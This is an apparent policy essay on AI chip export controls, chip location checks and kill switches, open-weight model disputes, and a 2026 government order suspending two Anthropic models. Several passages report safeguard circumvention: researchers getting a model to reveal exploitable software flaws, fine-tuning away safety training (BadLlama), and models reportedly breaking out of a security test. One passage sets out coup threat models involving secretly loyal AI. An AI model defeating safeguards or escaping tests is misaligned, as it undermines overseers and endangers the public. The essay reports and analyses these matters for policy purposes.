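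A later version appears in an amendment to the House defence bill by a Michigan congressman, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It dates from 28 June and gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism must reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another country that the Commerce Secretary names. It can take any of these forms:

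- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmation by an American company, or another company the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- a delay-based location check
- another method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary judges good enough

The chip itself might therefore never have to report anything. The Secretary could require delay checks in a country with a lot of smuggling and accept inventories in another. The bill doesn't cover chips for gaming computers or chips inside the United States.

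The bill does not require reports on workloads. It also says that nothing in it may be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not ban them. A second part of the bill requires the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and lets the Secretary later require stronger mechanisms. A remote lock would arguably fit that description, and the bill does not change the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The Secretary must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when setting these later requirements, but Congress could protect owners better by forbidding remote shutdown.

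The bill also lets the department keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of every covered chip, and demand the information it needs from anyone who makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips. The bill does not define "end-user". If officials decided the term included a cloud company's customers, a law about missing hardware would also give the government a list of who rents AI chips. Defining the end-user as only the data centre's operator would avoid this.

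Some supporters of chip controls think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, was discussing the March version, which required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks. The June version is weaker on this point because it says only that the rule "may" include that duty.

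The House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final package. Her unnamed sources said the bill had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign.

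### The dispute over kill switches

China raised the question of backdoors before Nvidia published its position on them. On 31 July 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

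China had another reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion was hard to disprove, because a customer's tests can hardly show that a chip contains no secret function.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments in a blog post on 5 August. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers would eventually find and use any secret control. He accepted features that help owners find or manage their devices, such as software for locating a lost phone, as long as the user chooses them. A built-in kill switch is different because the owner cannot remove it.

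In a January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers argued for more control. They proposed giving data-centre chips a secure module that would let them run only with an up-to-date licence, which the regulator could decline to renew if the owner broke the rules. They thought this could work without secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, and noted that many phones and games consoles already contain hardware that blocks unauthorised software. They also wanted more research and testing before governments relied on such a system.

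An expiring licence is safer than a shutdown command in one respect, because there is no "off" signal for a hacker to send. But to the owner it is still a kill switch, because somebody else can stop the machine by not renewing the licence. A fault in the licensing service could also stop chips in hospitals and banks that had broken no rules. The researchers would reply that a licence makes a smuggled chip useless, while a location check only reveals the smuggling. That is an advantage for a government that cannot send inspectors to China.

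It also depends on hardware that resists tampering by its owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100 appears to have protection against reinstalling old software, but this protection is probably not secure enough. A smuggler who could restore an earlier version might remove the licence requirement. With a location check, removing the software would at least stop the chip from reporting, which investigators could notice.

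### What Nvidia built

Four months after Reber's post, Nvidia confirmed it was developing optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that collects read-only data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

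In early November 2026, Nvidia made the previously optional software a requirement for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official partners, a status that brings preferential access to chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the tool did not by default oblige customers to share their location with Nvidia or the US government. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

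Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. It says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of what it sells in a year. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. It also has not said when the duty begins or exactly how it will verify location during audits, so outsiders cannot yet judge how easily a smuggler could fool it.

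These requirements weaken Reber's argument about choice, because a cloud company in Singapore now risks losing its supply of chips if it refuses the software, even though no law requires it to install anything. They don't contradict his objection to kill switches, since read-only software cannot turn a chip off.

Nvidia sells Fleet Intelligence mainly for managing data centres, so besides location it can show power use, faults and how busy each chip is. These figures do not expose a customer's prompts, but they reveal a little about the workload. If 20,000 chips run at full power for two months, anyone with the figures can guess that somebody is training a large model. A location audit does not need this information, so Nvidia could offer foreign customers a separate program that only responds to location checks.

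| System | Reports location? | Reports workloads? | Can stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check alone | Yes, roughly | No, though it shows when a chip is on | No |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Only if the Secretary chooses that method | Not required | Not required, but not banned |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Partly, through data on how busy chips are | No |
| CNAS's operating licence | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, when the licence expires |

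### How far the Clipper comparison goes

Reber compared these proposals to the Clipper chip of the 1990s. The comparison is apt because both plans put a secret key in every chip and require the owner to trust a distant institution. Both may also drive away foreign customers, a risk that worried American technology companies in the 1990s and that China's questions about the H20 raised again. Both also create records worth stealing, and a list of where all the advanced AI chips are would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

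But Clipper was dangerous because its keys could decrypt private calls and the government planned to hold copies of them. A location check does not create that danger, because its key only signs a random number and can stay inside the chip. Someone who broke into a landmark server could hide a smuggled chip or learn where others were, but could not read what anyone was computing. Customers can also inspect open-source software such as Nvidia's, while the government kept Clipper's cipher secret.

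Companies that want to train frontier models also have far fewer alternatives to Nvidia's chips than telephone customers had to Clipper in the 1990s, when anyone could encrypt with free software. These companies will therefore probably accept a condition that telephone customers rejected. This makes a location rule easier to enforce, but it also leaves buyers less able to stop the government or Nvidia from demanding more. Nvidia can add functions through software updates long after it sells the chips.

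The comparison is much stronger for remote disabling. Anyone who held the shutdown key, including a thief, could stop machines belonging to thousands of companies. The damage might be worse than a leak of private calls, because hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly depend on the same chips.

### Checking chips by post

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a method that requires no software. The Bureau of Industry and Security would randomly select chips by serial number and tell the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and return it. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to deliver them in time.

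Checking a small random sample of chips would often be enough to detect smuggling. Suppose a company has bought 2,000 chips and secretly sent 200 of them to China. A request for 20 chips chosen at random would include at least one of the missing ones about 88 per cent of the time. Removing 20 chips should not disrupt a large data centre, which already replaces faulty ones. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, engineers replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, equivalent to nine in every 2,000.

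This approach reveals much less about an honest owner than software that runs all day does. It still needs a register of who bought which chip, and it would not detect a diversion until the next request. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica with a copied serial number.

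## Do these rules concentrate AI in a few companies?

Some of these rules favour large companies, and the American chip rule of November 2026 explicitly favours American ones. But AI was concentrated before most of the rules existed, because very few organisations could afford the chips.

A security rule can help a large company in three ways. Compliance may cost a small firm as much as a large one. A company that officials already trust may get a licence more easily than a newcomer. And a rule may restrict free alternatives to the large company's products, such as open-weight models. Costs and licences mainly affect businesses, but restrictions on open-weight models would also take away one of the most private ways to use AI.

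### Who already owned the chips

The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024, and that Meta, Amazon and Google together bought almost 590,000. If each chip cost $30,000, Microsoft's purchases would have cost about $14.6 billion, which no university and few governments could match.

Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim surveyed 500 large AI computing clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies owned about 40 per cent of the clusters' combined computing power in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. The survey covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so these figures are approximate. AI safety laws cannot have caused the change, since California's SB 53 took effect only in 2026.

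Law has had more influence on which countries have the chips. The same survey placed about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. American export controls have restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Without them, China's share would probably be larger, because Chinese companies had money to spend. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including weaker versions designed to comply with the controls.

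### Compliance costs

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois largely spare small firms, because most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If writing safety plans, testing models and answering officials costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but $5 million is small compared with the cost of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that can each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would cost about $56 million, even if the chips always ran at full speed.

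The EU AI Act has no revenue test, so a start-up that trains a single model above the Act's threshold has the same core duties as Google. But the Code of Practice lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways.

Evidence from the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, suggests that compliance costs can help large firms, though the advantage does not always last. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of the year, but concentration remained higher in advertising.

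The November 2026 chip rule has no exemption for small suppliers. A firm that sells a few servers to a foreign data centre must ask how the data centre checks its customers, as Nvidia's largest distributors must. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts "a significant new compliance burden" throughout the supply chain. A large distributor can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of sales.

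### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. It divided countries into three tiers:

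- The United States and 18 allied destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally get chips for use in this group without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Officials would normally refuse a licence.
- All other countries, including Poland, India and Malaysia. Buyers there could get limited numbers of chips.

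A buyer in the last group could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. Microsoft bought nearly ten times that many chips in 2024. The United States could up to double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips.

A company could avoid the country cap by getting one of two kinds of approval as a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to complete an application process that the bureau called intensive, disclose business ties to governments and armed forces in the embargoed countries, and accept security conditions.

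National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. Each company had a separate limit in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 5.06 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The bureau chose these limits to keep the companies' clusters about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Universal status was only for companies based in the United States or the allied group. One approval covered data centres in most of the world, although the company had to give the bureau 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new one. It also had to distribute its computing power as follows:

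1. At least 75 per cent had to stay in the United States and the allied countries.
2. No more than 7 per cent could be in any single country outside that group.
3. An American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American company that owned a million H100s would thus have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the ordinary cap for the whole country.

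Officials had reason to want so much control, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips and a thief can immediately copy a stolen model to any country. The rule would also have stopped the largest American companies from moving most of their chips abroad. But it made official approval very valuable. In 2027, a single company with national status could have installed more than six times as many chips in Malaysia as all the buyers there with ordinary licences combined. A company that already had lawyers in Washington and secure data centres would have found that approval much easier to get.

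The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In a statement quoted by Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The bureau also complained, in a part of the statement quoted by the risk-data company Kharon, that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested too. The bureau formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. According to the new rule, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the old one "has never been enforced", so nobody can measure its effect on competition.

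### The exemption for American buyers

The new rule drops the country caps and removes the licence requirement for buyers in many middle-group countries, such as Poland. But it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Buyers based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

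Suppose a Malaysian company and an American company each order 5,000 chips for neighbouring sites in Johor. The Malaysian company has to wait for officials to decide on its licence, while the American company needs no country licence and can start building sooner. A Japanese competitor also needs a licence, although it could have applied for universal status under the Diffusion Rule. A separate limit on renting chips to Chinese companies applies to all three.

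| Company and site | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | With universal status, up to 7 per cent of its computing power | No country licence if the exporter reports monthly |
| Japanese company in Malaysia | With universal status, up to 7 per cent of its computing power | Licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | About 1,700 H100s a year freely; more with a licence or national status | Licence |
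| Polish company in Poland | About 1,700 H100s a year freely; more with a licence or national status | No country licence |

One security argument for the exemption is that American prosecutors can reach an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one. This is true, but nationality is a poor guide to honesty. One of the men charged in the Super Micro smuggling case was an executive at Super Micro, an American company.

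The exemption depends on nationality, so an American start-up qualifies as easily as Microsoft. But few start-ups build data centres in Southeast Asia, so the large American cloud companies will probably benefit most. A fairer rule would exempt any company that passed the same security checks. The Diffusion Rule's national status worked roughly like that, but the new rule abolished that status along with the caps.

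Foreign companies also depend on their own governments for licences. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the bureau. The Vanguard USA reports that shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A country that wants licences for its companies has a strong reason to monitor them.

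Another part of the November rule could protect established chip designers. A factory that makes certain advanced chips needs a licence to hand them over unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight warns that designers based in some countries, including Israel, cannot become authorized, and that those not already approved face immediate disruption. A new Israeli firm could wait longer to sell its chips than an approved rival, even if its design were better.

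### What open-weight models do for privacy

Restrictions on open-weight models would affect privacy more directly. Someone who has downloaded such a model can run it on her own machine without opening an account or sending her prompts to anyone, so no company has a log that a reviewer could read or a court could demand. A lawyer, for example, can ask about a client's confidential file while offline. Police could still seize her laptop, and the program may save a history, but she can delete that history herself.

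Running a model on your own computer works best with small models. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on many ordinary laptops. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent those chips, and the cloud company would know who they were, even if it did not record what they asked.

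Open weights also let private chatbots compete with the large laboratories. Confer and Lumo both run open-weight models, so a broad ban would affect people who have never downloaded a model.

### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over open weights intensified after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the model nearly matched the best American models. Around 20 July, reports said the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The government was divided. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had publicly supported open-weight AI, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

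On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let organisations control their own data. They also argued that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one breach or failure can harm many users, and outsiders may not be able to detect it. They added that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but opposed a ban as the remedy.

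The signatories had money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every new model that needs chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, but Anthropic was not among them.

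Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect his industry from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for stricter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

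Critics doubt that this differs from a ban as much as Amodei suggested. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) regards distillation as a form of learning and accuses Anthropic of opposing the methods that make open models good. He also thinks American restrictions would leave developers elsewhere building on Chinese models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has been sued for training on pirated books. The Next Web notes that when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other models already offered the same capability.

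These criticisms are strongest on distillation, where Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest. They are much weaker on testing, because the tests would apply to Anthropic's models too and would exempt less capable ones. But a testing rule could favour large companies if each test cost millions of dollars or officials took months to approve a result. A government could reduce that advantage by paying for the tests and setting a deadline for decisions.

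### Released weights cannot be recalled

The safety case against some open releases starts from the fact that nobody can recall the copies. If users discover that an open-weight model will help design a pathogen, its developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. A chatbot refuses dangerous requests mainly because its developer trained it on examples of refusals, which changed its parameters. Someone who has the parameters can train the model again on examples in which it complies. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. A separate filter is even easier to avoid because the user can leave it out.

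The letter replies that many researchers can inspect an open model and find its flaws. That helps defenders when they can fix the flaws quickly, as programmers often can with software. Amodei argues that biology is different because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. He admits that this is a worry rather than a finding and wants tests to settle the question.

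Closed models can also be unsafe. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test, which Mishcon de Reya considers evidence against relying on closed systems. The incident does show that a laboratory can lose control of a model it has never released, but OpenAI could still stop the models on its own machines.

A less intrusive safeguard is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several small models without material related to biological threats. The models resisted learning it when later trained on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method would also be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much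 the same knowledge.

A government that wants to restrict open-weight models should therefore restrict only those that testing has shown to have a dangerous capability. Even that would work only before release, and only on developers the government can regulate. The Diffusion Rule controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted all open-weight models.

### Laws that protect a right to compute

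Some American legislators want to limit such rules in advance. Montana passed the first state law of this kind, the Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. Under the act, any government restriction on people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This standard closely resembles the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

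If a Montana agency required everyone who rents a server to show a passport, a customer could argue that the order covered far more people than necessary. A check limited to customers who rent thousands of chips would probably be easier to defend. The act also lists interests that can justify a restriction, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. It requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy.

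The act binds only Montana's state and local governments, so federal export controls still apply there. Private companies can also still set their own restrictions. OpenAI can ask customers in Montana for identity documents, and cloud providers can refuse to serve them. Montana's legislature could repeal the act or override it with a later law. New Hampshire legislators proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution, which is much harder to change than a statute.

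The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has adopted a model bill based on the same idea, and legislators in Ohio have introduced a version. These bills protect laptop owners and owners of vast data centres alike. They can stop a state from making it harder for newcomers to compete, but they don't lower the price of chips.

### Concentrated control as a security risk

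*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that too few people will control dangerous AI, whereas supporters of strict controls usually worry that too many will obtain it. Someone who seizes power today needs help from many others. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can resign, and an assistant can tell a journalist about the plan. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group might no longer need their consent.

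Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and that loyalty could stay hidden while the armed forces and government agencies adopted the model. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They include presidents and generals among the possible culprits, as well as the heads of AI companies.

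No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace much of an army or a civil service. An AI company would also still depend on outsiders for electricity, chips and legal protection. Still, if a licensing system leaves only two or three companies able to build the most advanced models, inspectors can watch them more easily, but a president attempting a coup would also need to pressure fewer people, a risk that security officials can easily overlook.

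Open weights would help less than their supporters hope, because someone who controls a million chips can do far more with a model than someone running the same model on a laptop. Davidson and colleagues want several independent institutions, rather than everyone, to have access to the most dangerous capabilities. They also want tests for hidden loyalties and rules against using AI to seize power.

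Some proposals would monitor the people who run AI companies and governments. A company would record how its own staff used its most powerful systems, and no executive could use them without such controls. Outside auditors could then check whether a chief executive had asked a model for help with something illegal, without reading customers' conversations.

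## Who can order an AI model switched off?

No American law expressly gives the government the power to switch off an AI model, but in June 2026 an export order had that effect. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. No judge reviewed the order first. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed laws that would explicitly let the government stop a model, but the proposals differ widely on when it could do so.

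### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations, for use in defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

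The government learned of the Amazon report. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside Anthropic's.

A US government order to block foreign access to two Anthropic models reached the company at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company shut off both models within hours but kept its older ones running. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than hardware.

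On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

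### What reasons the government gave

Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It did not explain how foreign military intelligence might use the models, although one of its two legal grounds depended on that risk.

About a month after the order, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, publicly told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

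Sacks said the failure was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check much of it because the other models are public. The company also says the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. If so, it is hard to see why the government needed a worldwide ban.

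Officials still had reason to worry. Anthropic itself says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable has the same underlying model, so someone who completely defeated its safeguards would have much the same tool. Anthropic says nobody had done so by 30 June, but it expects that someone eventually will.

### Is an answer from an AI model an export?

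The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler said they also do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

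Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the department relied on. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is a poor match for the order, which also covered a Canadian programmer in San Francisco and a schoolteacher in Leeds.

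There is also a dispute about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone using Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that exchange a release of the technology.

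The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay replies that the rules already deal with a similar case. Under those rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form that a computer runs) is not treated as an export, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's position is at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But the letter restricted the models themselves, including their answers to questions about cooking. I think the critics have the stronger case, particularly because the bureau had held for years that remote use of a computer was not an export. That earlier view also makes the bureau's later rule on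 rented chips harder to defend.

No court has had to settle the matter quickly. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order exceeds the government's powers or violates the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The firm had employees in Canada who could not lawfully use Fable. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

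### Why a nationality rule leads to identity checks

The order gave AI companies a strong reason to ask users for identity documents, though it did not require anyone to show one. A company can obey such an order by cutting off only foreigners if it knows its users' nationalities, but otherwise it has to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

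Such checks would be more intrusive than age checks. The export rules do not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a company would have to ask about immigration status as well as look at passports, or it would wrongly exclude many US residents. Most American driving licences do not show citizenship, so many citizens would need another document. Cryptographic credentials could reduce what the company learns, but an issuer would first have to check each person's status.

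The rule's benefit would be small, since a foreign spy could borrow or steal an American's account. The rule also excluded people who might have helped. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign employees could stop a company's own researchers from fixing the fault that worries the government.

Anthropic eventually solved the problem without checking anyone's nationality. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, for every user. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests, which is a drawback, but it does not create a database of people's citizenship. An order to restrict the dangerous capability would have been less intrusive than one that excluded a class of people.

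### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

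The promise to report malicious activity matters for users. Congress has not required AI companies to tell the government about hackers they find on their services, but the department got Anthropic to commit to this in exchange for ending an order of doubtful legality. Anthropic describes the commitment more narrowly, as notifying officials of significant misuse patterns and ways around its safeguards, and does not mention handing over ordinary users' conversations. But no statute limits what the government can ask for next time, and customers had no part in the negotiation.

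An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before releasing it. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they did not follow the system, a threat that makes it voluntary mainly in name.

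Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all of them. Some European politicians called the American power a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI. The EU has a similar power, but it is written into a public law, the AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine the provider for refusing.

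### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the June order arrived. The company had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In February the Pentagon labeled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. It can shut a company out of military contracts.

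Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected in particular to mass surveillance of Americans. As Mondaq explains, the authorities can buy records of people's movements, online activity and relationships without a warrant. One record may show only that an unidentified person's phone is at a certain address every night, and another that the same phone was at a clinic on Tuesday. A capable AI model can combine these with public property records to identify the owner, then do the same for millions of other people. The law on searches developed when such work took a detective many hours.

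A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. In mid-June, Rozenshtein wrote that the company was still fighting the designation in court. Bove described relations on 1 July as an uneasy truce.

The two disputes show that the balance of power between a state and a company can vary. The Pentagon wanted a product on terms that Anthropic would not accept, so Anthropic could refuse, at the risk of losing business, and ask a court to limit the punishment. The June order did not depend on Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic complied the same evening.

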